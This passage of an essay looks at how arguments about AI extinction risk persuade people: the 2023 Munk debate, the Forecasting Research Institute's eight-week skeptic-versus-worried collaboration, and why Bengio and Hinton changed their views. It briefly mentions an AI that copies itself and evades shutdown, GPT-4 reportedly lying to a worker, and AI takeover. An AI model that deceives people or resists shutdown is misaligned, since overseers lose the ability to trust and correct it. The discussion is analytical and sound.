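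Von Wendt put more weight on how the speakers came across. Bengio and Tegmark held nearly identical views, while Mitchell dismissed the danger entirely and LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible. This made LeCun look like the moderate, and undecided listeners may have sided with him. Von Wendt also thought that the skeptics' arguments were more familiar, since everyone has heard that people always fear new technology. He admitted that he was heavily biased and that this part of his analysis was speculative. He also assumed that the skeptics had won with weaker arguments, but some of the audience may simply have found those arguments stronger.

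Viewers also disagreed about tone. Von Wendt thought Mitchell's dismissiveness had harmed her reputation, while a commenter replied that it looked like confidence and had helped her. Related research gives some reason to doubt that her tone mattered much either way. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* reports that hostile rebuttals on social media were about as persuasive as civil ones.

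None of these explanations is needed for a three-point swing, since the motion started with high support and the ballot was unreliable. The debate is therefore poor evidence for any advice on how to present AI risk. But it counts against Von Wendt's initial expectation that Bengio and Tegmark would win easily, because a large gain for their side would probably have shown up even in an unreliable ballot.

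### Whom the debaters meant to persuade

The format made the debate a demonstration for an audience. The interviews Griffiths recorded before anyone knew the result also suggest that the debaters were thinking about the public. LeCun said his turbojet comparison was the main point he would "try to convince the audience of".

Mitchell was concerned about news coverage of AI. She said newspapers had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker and lied to him to pass a test meant to keep out bots, when a human had prompted it and carried out every action. She feared that talk of extinction would harm how people think about AI and deprive them of some of its benefits. Bengio wanted faster regulation and more research, and said he was taking part because he had to try his best. Only Tegmark spoke at length about other researchers. He blamed his pessimism largely on how "flippant and dismissive" many of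 them had been, but was encouraged that famous researchers and company heads had recently signed statements about the danger. He did not say that he hoped to change LeCun's or Mitchell's mind.

Griffiths asked all four debaters which argument on the other side they took most seriously. The skeptics answered more directly. Mitchell named malicious use, though she thought society was resilient enough to withstand it. LeCun named the problem of designing AI to be safe. He said that current language models are "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if they reached human-level intelligence, which he did not believe they would do. He had in mind a different design that he expected to be safe, but nobody had built it, so he could not say whether it worked. Tegmark and Bengio gave reasons for hope instead of naming an argument against their position, though Griffiths had suggested that kind of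 answer when he asked them.

LeCun's answer comes close to what Byrnes thinks is the biggest reason they disagree. LeCun believes he knows roughly how to build an obedient human-level AI, whereas Byrnes expects the same design to produce AIs that pursue their own interests with no regard for people. If LeCun accepted Byrnes's view, he would also have to give up his argument that good people will have better AI, because nobody would have an AI that reliably did what good people wanted. Anyone trying to persuade LeCun would have spent the evening on the details of his design, which most of the audience would not have followed. That conversation would suit a long private collaboration like those some skeptics and worried experts tried elsewhere.

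Byrnes would instead try to convince Mitchell that nobody should be 99% sure that human-level AI is more than 30 years away, and that 30 years is soon enough to plan for. He would also separate two meanings of common sense, knowing that people consider murder wrong and caring about it, because a machine might know this without caring, as some human psychopaths do. A commenter on Von Wendt's post thought that Bengio and Tegmark had missed their chance to make this point. That criticism is only partly fair, because the summary of the recording includes an argument that it is naive to expect a smarter AI to care about humans.

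Mitchell wanted scientific support for the claim that AI could end humanity. In his last point to her, Byrnes replies that it is reasonable to consider some dangers before anyone can measure them. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching, nobody could calculate the chance that the aliens would destroy us, but it would be wrong to call that chance negligible. However, the comparison assumes that dangerous AI is visibly on its way, which is part of what Mitchell disputed.

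No debater announced a change of position, which is unsurprising because all of them had heard the other side before. LeCun and Bengio had discussed much of it in the 2019 thread, and Mitchell had opposed Russell on a similar motion for the Munk Debates podcast, as CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) records.

### Experiments on answering a skeptic in public

Schmid and Betsch (2019), in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, ran six experiments on how an audience responds to someone who rejects well-established science. Most were about vaccines, and one was about climate change. Participants heard or read the arguments in the format of a radio show, according to CHOP's *News & Views*, a vaccine bulletin for healthcare workers.

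The experiments compared two kinds of reply. As Scientific American explains, a topic rebuttal answers misinformation with facts, while a technique rebuttal exposes the method that makes it misleading. For example, if a speaker says vaccines should be 100% safe, a topic rebuttal describes how safe they are, and a technique rebuttal points out that no medical product could meet that standard. When nobody replied, listeners became less favourable to vaccination and less willing to get vaccinated. Either kind of reply reduced the damage. Schmid and Betsch found no evidence that using both worked better than using one, or that replying backfired, even among groups they considered vulnerable, such as American conservatives.

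*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports a follow-up with 887 participants. The researchers told participants about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine for it, then showed them a mock television discussion. Participants rated their attitudes to the vaccine and their intention to get it before and after. The first of three experiments used 101 psychology students, enough to detect an effect of *d* = 0.34 (about a third of a standard deviation), a figure chosen because earlier studies had found effects of about this size. The discussion made students less favourable to the vaccine, and a rebuttal reduced the harm to their attitudes. The rebuttal's effect on their intention to get vaccinated was only marginally significant.

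Across the three experiments, having five scientific advocates face one opponent worked no better than having three on each side. Warning viewers beforehand that a balanced panel can misrepresent the evidence did help. Schmid and colleagues faced the same choice as people who do outreach on AI risk, and they chose the listeners. They did not recruit people who already rejected vaccination, because such people are less willing to change their minds than the general public.

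The comparison with AI risk is imperfect, mainly because these experiments start from a settled scientific consensus. Researchers agree that approved vaccines are beneficial, so it is clear who is spreading misinformation and who is correcting it. Researchers disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, and two Turing Award winners took opposite sides in Toronto, so a warning about false balance would have been unjustified there. Technique rebuttals would also be hard to apply fairly, because each side could accuse the other of setting an impossible standard. Tegmark wanted companies to prove that powerful systems are safe before releasing them, and Mitchell wanted scientific evidence of a catastrophe that has never happened.

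Participants in the experiments also could not have had an opinion about the vaccine beforehand, because the disease was invented, whereas people who buy tickets to a debate on AI probably have one about AI. The experiments mainly compared replying with staying silent, and in Toronto both sides spoke. They are most useful for someone deciding whether to accept an invitation. If a program will feature a confident skeptic anyway, the worried side probably does better by sending somebody, and the same is true for skeptics when the other guest is predicting doom. If declining would cancel the event, the experiments offer little guidance. Schmid and Betsch were cautious even about vaccines. Singal, a journalist who covered their work, quotes them as calling public debate "only one building block" in the effort against misinformation.

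### Other audiences

Comparable votes on AI risk are scarce. The six Munk Debates held between the AI debate and November 2026 were all on other subjects. A different series asked its audience to vote on the motion "Don't Trust the Promises of Artificial Intelligence". Before that debate, 30% were in favour, 41% were against and 29% were undecided, according to VICE's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence*. The motion was about whether AI would live up to its promises, so the result would be weak evidence of views on existential risk. But that vote improved on Munk's by counting undecided people separately, whereas the Munk figures divide the whole audience between "yes" and "no". Some of the people who switched in Toronto may have had no real opinion to begin with.

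The worried side did gain ground at the better-measured Harvard event of March 2026, where it faced no opponent. The difference between the two results could come from the missing opponent, the audience, how the organisers asked the question, or three years of AI progress. Neither poll measured machine learning researchers separately, so the Toronto vote doesn't show how a debate affects a skeptic's students and colleagues, who might respond quite differently from the general public.

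## Eight weeks of structured argument between skeptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, paid 22 people to argue with each other about AI risk for eight weeks. Half thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely, and half thought it fairly likely. Unlike the speakers in Toronto shortly afterward, who had one evening, they had no audience to win over. In this method, called adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what separates them and what would settle it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened, and the journal Risk Analysis published a version in 2025.

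### The 2022 tournament

The project grew out of a disagreement that an earlier project had failed to resolve. For four months in 2022, the institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction. The tournament rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for writing explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

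The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers thought the tournament was not a fair test. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months was too little time to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. Others complained that participants had stopped engaging, or that few of the experts knew much about machine learning. If these critics were right, more time and better advocates would have brought the groups together, and the institute designed the 2023 project partly to test this.

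### Who took part and what they did

The organisers recruited the skeptics from the tournament, choosing people who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The worried group was made up of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then searched more widely.

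The funder therefore helped choose one side's advocates, and its staff recommended some of the skeptics' reading. This may have given the worried side a good team, which would make its failure to persuade more informative. But the group may also have come largely from one social circle, in which case its estimates might not represent those of worried researchers in general.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view and then look for cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Between calls, participants argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when a discussion became combative. Most of the skeptics also attended three question sessions with outside experts on AI risk, including one from DeepMind. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried participant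 for 31. Skeptics had more to read and also chose to spend longer on their forecasts.

These conditions favoured persuasion. Rosenberg and colleagues refer to participants only by aliases, so a skeptic could change their mind without doing so publicly, whereas LeCun was posting on his own Facebook page.

### Who moved

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

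| Estimated chance | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Worried group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by 5.02 percentage points, and 5 of those came from the worried group's median falling. The changes were more alike in proportion, since the worried median fell by a fifth and the skeptics' median rose by a fifth. But the skeptics moved in both directions. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one more raised an estimate only to correct a typing error. Their mean fell even though their median rose. In the worried group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one.

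Much of the worried group's shift probably had little to do with the skeptics. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI. Three of the six who became less worried cited this attention as their reason, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Of the others, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had come to think an AI takeover was more likely relative to a catastrophe, and one gave no reason. So at most a few people seem to have changed their estimates because of the discussions.

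Participants in this kind of work often change their minds only a little. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars asked about their own adversarial collaborations said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the 2023 participants had only arguments and each other's forecasts.

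### What they understood and still disputed

At the end, the institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory deserves little weight without real examples. The worried group gave nearly the same arguments for the skeptics' side. The skeptics could explain why alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its designers intend) might be difficult, and why competition might make developers careless.

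This is good evidence that the two groups did not disagree simply because they misunderstood each other. However, the researchers themselves judged how well the summaries matched, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary also noticed that the skeptics' account of the worried group's case left out a claim from that group's own list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

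The omission matters because the two ways of counting steps give very different answers. Suppose that extinction requires four separate things to go wrong, each with a 20% chance. The risk is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16%.

Now suppose that survival requires three things to go right, each with a 90% chance. The risk is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 27%.

These numbers are invented, and both calculations assume that the steps are independent, but the results are close to the two groups' medians. Someone who starts from the first picture can follow every step of the second and still find its starting point odd. Rosenberg and colleagues describe similar differences in what each side treated as normal. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while worried participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after a more intelligent species arrived.

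The groups agreed on more than their headline estimates suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The institute also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human well-being.

| When a bad outcome happens | Skeptics | Worried group |
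|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(The rows do not add up because each figure is a separate median.)

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) made this long-run agreement its main point. Part of the agreement comes from asking a broader question, since a miserable future is easier to imagine than one without people. But even before 2100, the worried group's estimate on the broader question was only about five times the skeptics', compared with more than 160 times on existential catastrophe. Some skeptics also objected to being treated as unconcerned, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". With skeptics like these, outreach about what to do may be more productive than outreach about how large the risk is.

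### How the project scored cruxes

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the best into 33 questions to be forecast in about ten minutes each and four to be forecast in about an hour each. Nearly all were about events by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and what they would think the risk of catastrophe was if the answer was "yes". The researchers calculated what each participant's risk estimate would be if the answer was "no".

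They could do so because a consistent person's present estimate is the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would then raise her estimate to 28%. If *x* is her estimate after a "no",

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × *x* = 20%,

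so *x* is about 15.7%.

A good crux has a real chance of going either way and would change the estimate a lot. To combine these, the researchers measured how much uncertainty the answer would remove on average. The uncertainty in a probability *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*),

which is zero when a person is certain and greatest at 50%. For Alice, the value of the question is

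*H*(20%) − [0.35 × *H*(28%) + 0.65 × *H*(15.7%)].

This is about 2% of *H*(20%), so learning the answer would remove about 2% of her uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen.

Alice's 2% was typical of the best questions. The worried group's top question for 2030 had a median score of 2.43%, and the skeptics' had 1.15%. People's own favourite questions scored higher, with medians of about 5% in the worried group and 10% among the skeptics. Many popular topics had a median score of zero in both groups, including faster American economic growth and a law requiring tests before AI systems are released.

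The researchers also calculated how much the answer to a question would narrow the gap between each skeptic and each worried participant. The best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. Its answer would narrow the gap most for 49 of the 121 pairs.

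The researchers illustrated this with a skeptic, alias Blake, who put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, from the worried group, who put it at 22.9%. A "yes" would raise Yael's estimate to 30.5% and barely change Blake's, widening the gap. A "no", which both expected, would lower Yael's to 19.4%. Averaged over both answers, the gap narrows by about one percentage point. So even the best shared test would bring the groups together mainly by reassuring worried people if nothing happened.

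### Demonstrations and theory

Real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would affect skeptics more than further theory would. If METR or a similar evaluator concluded that an AI system had such abilities, the median skeptic's estimate of AI risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If AI systems caused two disasters, the second larger than the first, it would rise to 1.3%. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a theoretical solution, the median worried expert's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, but the median skeptic's would not change.

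Laboratory examples would not be enough. A question about four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing instrumental convergence in different domains had no value for the median person in either group. One worried participant thought such examples were too easy to produce. A skeptic had already reviewed a paper claiming one and expected more to follow. Skeptics wanted to see an ability that would matter outside the experiment.

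They also thought such evidence would probably not appear. The median skeptic gave the METR question a 1% chance of a "yes". Anyone with a very low estimate of the risk has to think this way to some extent to be consistent. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. An outreach worker who asks such a skeptic "what would change your mind?" should therefore expect an answer that the skeptic considers unlikely, and should not take it as evasion.

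### Approaching people singly or through their circle

For both groups, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was about their own peers. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The skeptics gave this a 5% chance and said it would raise their estimate to 1%. The worried group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The group gave this a 20% chance, and it would cut the group's own estimate to 6%.

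Neither group trusted the other's authorities as much. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered said the same change among alignment researchers would not affect their views. One explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". If 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists and other scientists endorsed instrumental convergence, the median person in each group would not change their view either.

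Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that if people who reason as they do had changed their minds, some surprising evidence must have turned up. They doubt that most participants were planning to defer to their peers. If they are right, a convert helps to persuade colleagues only when those colleagues can see the evidence that changed the convert's mind, so a convert won over by personal charm would not help.

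Both questions were also about change in groups rather than individuals. A skeptic persuaded alone may look to colleagues like an exception, whereas members of a laboratory who examine the same evidence together can see how people they trust react to it. This favours approaching a group together over approaching its members one at a time. It doesn't settle whether to begin with the leader, because a leader's reversal would carry weight with followers who trust the leader's reasoning, but the leader may also be watching respected colleagues. The same reasoning suggests that famous people from the worried side are poorly placed to persuade a different group.

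However, people may be wrong about what would change their minds. Worried participants often expected new AI policies to affect their estimates little, but several became less worried within weeks because policymakers had responded. Careful thought could also reverse an answer. In the quick forecasts, the median worried participant said the two growing disasters would raise the estimate to 37%, but in the hour-long version the figure was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. With 11 people in each group, most of the rankings could be due to chance, although the worried group's top questions held up relatively well.

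### What has happened since

Most of the cruxes run until 2030, but the forecasts already indicate which kinds of AI progress would change few minds. One question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, or one of the Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems that were unsolved in 2023. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance and the median worried participant 10%. Both groups expected such a solution to barely change their estimates of the risk, leaving skeptics at 0.12% and worried participants at 20%. The AI agent incidents of 2026 are closer to the evidence the skeptics asked for, but the METR question requires an evaluator to find all three abilities.

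The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) evaluates forecasts from the 2022 tournament on 38 questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, against 24.6% for the experts. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025. But forecasters had also been too optimistic about green technology, and over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

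### Whether failing to move good forecasters counts against the argument

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one which cannot persuade intelligent people chosen for their record of prediction is probably not an exception. The commenter also thought worried people have more reason to be biased, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. The commenter would have read the result quite differently if the skeptics had all risen to 1% or 2%.

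How much this should count depends on how often a sound argument would fail with the same people. Suppose somebody is 50% sure that the case for a high risk is sound, and that an unsound case would leave these skeptics unmoved 95% of the time. If a sound case would leave them unmoved 60% of the time, the result should reduce that confidence to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 39%.

If a sound case would fail 90% of the time, confidence should fall only to 49%.

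There are reasons to think the second figure is nearer the truth. The organisers chose skeptics who had taken part in the tournament and still put the risk below 1%, so the argument had already failed to persuade them once. Superforecasters also earned their reputations on much shorter-term questions. In one large comparison of their accuracy, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days, and nobody knows whether their skill extends to forecasts for 2100. Their poor forecasts of AI progress weaken their authority on this subject, though the tournament results give no reason to trust the worried side's long-term estimates either.

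The commenter was replying to another reader, who had suggested that the worried side needs long arguments because it predicts a break with history, while a skeptic can point out that nothing like this has happened before. The commenter thought this explanation was probably right but didn't help the worried side, since anyone who wants the truth should usually avoid positions that are hard to argue for. The worried participants also heard the skeptics' case, and their median estimate afterward was 20%. Several of them had strong forecasting records of their own.

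The result is therefore some evidence against the case for a high risk, but not the "extremely strong signal" the commenter took it for. It also gives worried people a reason to talk to skeptics they do not expect to convert, because a good skeptic can expose a weak step in their argument that allies have stopped noticing. One worried participant said the skeptics' most interesting and helpful point was how long it may take to integrate AI into the economy, a delay that would allow more time to notice problems.

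Someone who wants this kind of test, unlike someone who wants converts, should choose skeptics mainly for their willingness to spend 80 hours on the details, since fame is of little use. None of the 11 was selected for being a celebrated AI researcher with a public position to defend, so their response is weak evidence of how LeCun would respond to the same treatment. The time required would also be hard to justify by the number of converts. Going by each group's median hours, the participants alone spent roughly 1,200 hours, enough for a great many conversations with graduate students.

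## How Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton changed their minds

In the spring of 2023, Bengio and Hinton, two of the most eminent AI researchers, publicly changed their positions, while the Forecasting Research Institute's skeptics barely changed theirs. In March, Bengio signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hinton resigned from Google on 31 March, according to Lambert (2023), and on 1 May the New York Times published his warning that AI might one day take control from people. Neither man was taking part in a debate or a study at the time, so most of the evidence about why they changed their minds comes from their own accounts.

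### Bengio accepted the argument years before he acted on it

Bengio knew the case for AI risk well before ChatGPT. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay on his website, he recalls reading and evaluating a preprint of *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of advanced AI. He understood the argument that a machine's behaviour might diverge from what people intend, and it made him more aware of a possible existential risk. But he still thought that AI research was on a good course and that any existential risk was far in the future. He went back to his own project of giving neural networks the ability to reason deliberately.

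Bengio's reasons for not worrying were common. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. Advanced AI would probably also work differently from existing systems, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms in advance. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, an imaginary skeptic asks whether anyone could have worked out airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers, and Bengio answers that he used to think exactly like this.

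The same page contains a formula that helps explain how he could accept Russell's argument and carry on as before. It asks readers to estimate four probabilities, assuming that regulation stays much as it is:

- *A*: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- *B*: if *A* happens, someone will tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: if *A* happens, someone will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
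- *D*: if *A* happens, followed by *B* or *C*, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

*P*(*A*) × [1 − (1 − *P*(*B*)) × (1 − *P*(*C*))] × (1 − *P*(*D*)).

With invented probabilities of 1% for *A*, 50% each for *B* and *C*, and 60% for *D*, the risk is 0.01 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3%. If Russell's book, which is mainly about *C*, persuaded a reader to raise *C* from 50% to 90%, the risk would rise only to 0.38%. If the reader instead saw ChatGPT and raised *A* from 1% to 50%, leaving *C* at 50%, the risk would be 15%. An argument about control therefore makes little difference to someone who thinks the technology is far away, but someone who already accepts the argument can become very worried just by expecting the technology sooner.

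Bengio says that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than disappointed, because it had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then reasoned visibly better, although he thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. His own work gave him another reason to think the remaining gap in reasoning might be small, since he had spent more than two years on a method for closing it.

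Bengio's estimate for human-level AI fell from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. The FAQ gives his old range as 20 to 100 years and calls the new one a 95% interval, so the percentages are approximate. By his account, he then started reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. Russell's book had warned of a similar problem four years earlier.

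### Why he found it painful

Bengio had built his career on the idea that his research was good for humanity, and he now had to ask whether it was. He told Time that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone." In a TED talk, *The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (2025), he dates the realisation to January 2023, when he was trying out ChatGPT while his small grandson played with toys beside him. In the essay, he also mentions his grandson and admits that on some days he wished he could brush the subject away.

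Bengio thinks the same discomfort had kept him from questioning his earlier view. He writes that people want to believe their work is good, so they avoid thoughts to the contrary or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He says he too had been "somehow looking the other way". If he is right, telling researchers that their life's work endangers everyone may be an especially poor way to persuade them. But he gave this explanation after changing sides, and the same motive could now make it hard for him to change back. He acknowledges that biases probably still affect his thinking.

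### Hinton's argument about copies that share what they learn

Hinton's account of changing his mind starts in his last years at Google, when he tried to reduce the electricity AI uses by running it on hardware that worked more like a brain. An ordinary neural network stores the strengths of its connections as numbers that another computer can copy. In Hinton's design, those strengths would be physical properties of a particular chip. He told Joshua Rothman, who profiled him for the New Yorker, that such a machine might run on thirty watts instead of a megawatt. But nobody could copy its knowledge to another machine, so each one would "have to go to school". He called the approach "mortal computing" because the knowledge would die with the hardware.

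According to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, Hinton's system performed worse the more it resembled a brain. It used less power but transferred knowledge as slowly as a human teacher does. Hinton concluded that digital systems have an advantage he had underrated. In an interview on WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he described 10,000 copies of one network, each studying different data. When one copy learns something, it sends the others its weight changes, so they all learn it. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring. They have to use speech, which carries about 39 bits a second, according to Bengio. At that rate, one person would need about 13,000 years to recite a trillion weights of 16 bits each.

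Engineers could copy digital networks long before 2023, but Hinton changed his mind about how important this was. He had believed for about fifty years that the brain would stay ahead for the foreseeable future, and told Toronto Life, "I suddenly decided I was wrong."

Hinton had long tested whether a system had understanding by whether it could explain why a joke is funny, and chatbots had now passed that test. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding* quotes him as saying that Google's chatbots could do this before OpenAI's. He later asked ChatGPT to explain his own joke, "Fox News is an oxy moron." It said he was calling the channel fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that he was comparing the channel to the addictive drug OxyContin.

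Hinton probably changed his mind in late 2022 or early 2023, though Google's chatbots may have started the change sooner. He said that in 2022 he still believed the brain was superior. In early May 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views (Fortune, 2023). He told Lazarus, for *The godfather of AI* (2023), that he had been unable to sleep for months.

Hinton's argument about copies gives a reason to expect that digital systems will know far more than any person, but not that they will want control. For that part of his conclusion, he relies on instrumental convergence, as Russell did with his coffee robot. LeCun's reply to Russell, that engineers will add safeguards, applies equally to Hinton.

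Hinton had also accepted much of the older argument years earlier. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, recounts Hinton saying at the Royal Society that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". When the reporter asked whether people could control it, he said that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He gave a baby and its mother as an exception, because of biological hardwiring. Ten years later he proposed that exception as a solution, telling Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that developers should build AI to care about people as a mother cares about her child.

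Hinton's 2015 conversation with Bostrom also casts some doubt on his later memory. He told Zhao that he "wasn't very aware of the risks" while helping to develop AI. But he had told Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorise people, and when Bostrom asked why he did the research, he answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". His remark to Zhao may mean only that the risks seemed remote. Still, what Hinton and Bengio said before 2023 is better evidence of their old views than what they have said since.

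### New systems, old arguments or other people

New AI systems are the best-supported explanation for both changes, since both men cite them and the timing fits. Bengio had described in advance an ability that would impress him. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016), he said that a machine would understand language when it could read a paragraph and reasonably answer any question about it, and that researchers were still far from this. ChatGPT came much closer than anything he had seen.

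But chatbots can't be the whole explanation, because LeCun and many others saw the same ones and were not alarmed. Bengio and Hinton probably used the older arguments to work out what the chatbots implied. Both already thought that people might be unable to control machines smarter than themselves, so they only had to change their view of how soon such machines might exist. Someone who thinks control will be easy could accept the same forecast and welcome it.

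Hinton told Zhao that GPT-5 had disappointed him, but that he expected superintelligence sooner than he had in 2023, because so much more money and talent was going into the field.

The evidence that people around Bengio and Hinton persuaded them is much weaker. The most interesting candidate is David Krueger, now a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal. Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded, lists Bengio among the people Krueger worked with as a graduate student. Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that he was already worried about extinction when he went to study under Bengio, and hoped the experts would have good reasons not to be. He found that almost nobody was thinking about it and the topic was taboo. He says he has raised it at every chance for over a decade.

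Bengio had a student, Krueger, who was making the case for AI risk years before 2023. But Krueger does not claim in his testimony to have changed Bengio's mind, and Bengio does not credit him with it in his own accounts. In his essay, Bengio thanks Krueger in a list of 15 people without saying what any of them did. Krueger may have made the subject familiar and respectable to Bengio, or may have had no effect. Bengio does credit Russell's book, even though it did not change his course, so he seems willing to acknowledge influences. That is slight evidence against a decisive conversation with a student, since he never mentions one.

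In the one report of a colleague influencing Hinton, Toronto Life writes that Roger Grosse, a University of Toronto professor who also worked at the AI company Anthropic, urged him to speak up about his concerns. Hinton must already have had those concerns, so Grosse may have affected when or whether he went public, but this isn't evidence that Grosse caused them. The magazine does not say how much the urging mattered. The example is still useful for outreach, because it is much easier to encourage a researcher who is already worried to speak up than to convince one who isn't.

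There is no first-hand evidence that David Duvenaud or Ilya Sutskever changed Hinton's mind. Duvenaud, a colleague at Toronto, had specialised in AI safety for about two years by 2023, so the two could easily have discussed it. Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's, co-founded OpenAI. He began co-leading its team on controlling superintelligence in July 2023, after Hinton's announcement. In October 2023, Hinton named both men, along with Grosse, as leading researchers working on safety, according to *Geoffrey Hinton talks "responsible AI" at a packed Convocation Hall event* (Sorensen, 2023). He also praised Sutskever to Zhao as a visionary with strong technical skills. He did not say on either occasion that they had influenced his view of the risk.

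Neither man seems to have converted the other. Bengio told Time that they had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other." He later used Hinton's argument about digital systems, but the talk he cites for it is from May 2023, two months after he had signed the pause letter. When Toronto Life asked Hinton which of the three Turing Award winners the public should believe, he joked that he "would go for the supermajority." That two-to-one majority is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bengio and Hinton had similar training and were reacting to the same chatbots.

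All this evidence relies on people knowing what influenced them. They can usually name a book or a product that struck them, but they may not notice the effect of ten years of remarks from a student. The people around Bengio and Hinton may therefore have influenced them slowly, but the two men's accounts give no good reason to assume that this happened.

### Neither man had campaigned against the idea

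Some eminent researchers ridiculed fears of AI in the years before ChatGPT. In 2016 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about extinction from AI to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Bengio and Hinton said nothing like this in their interviews around that time.

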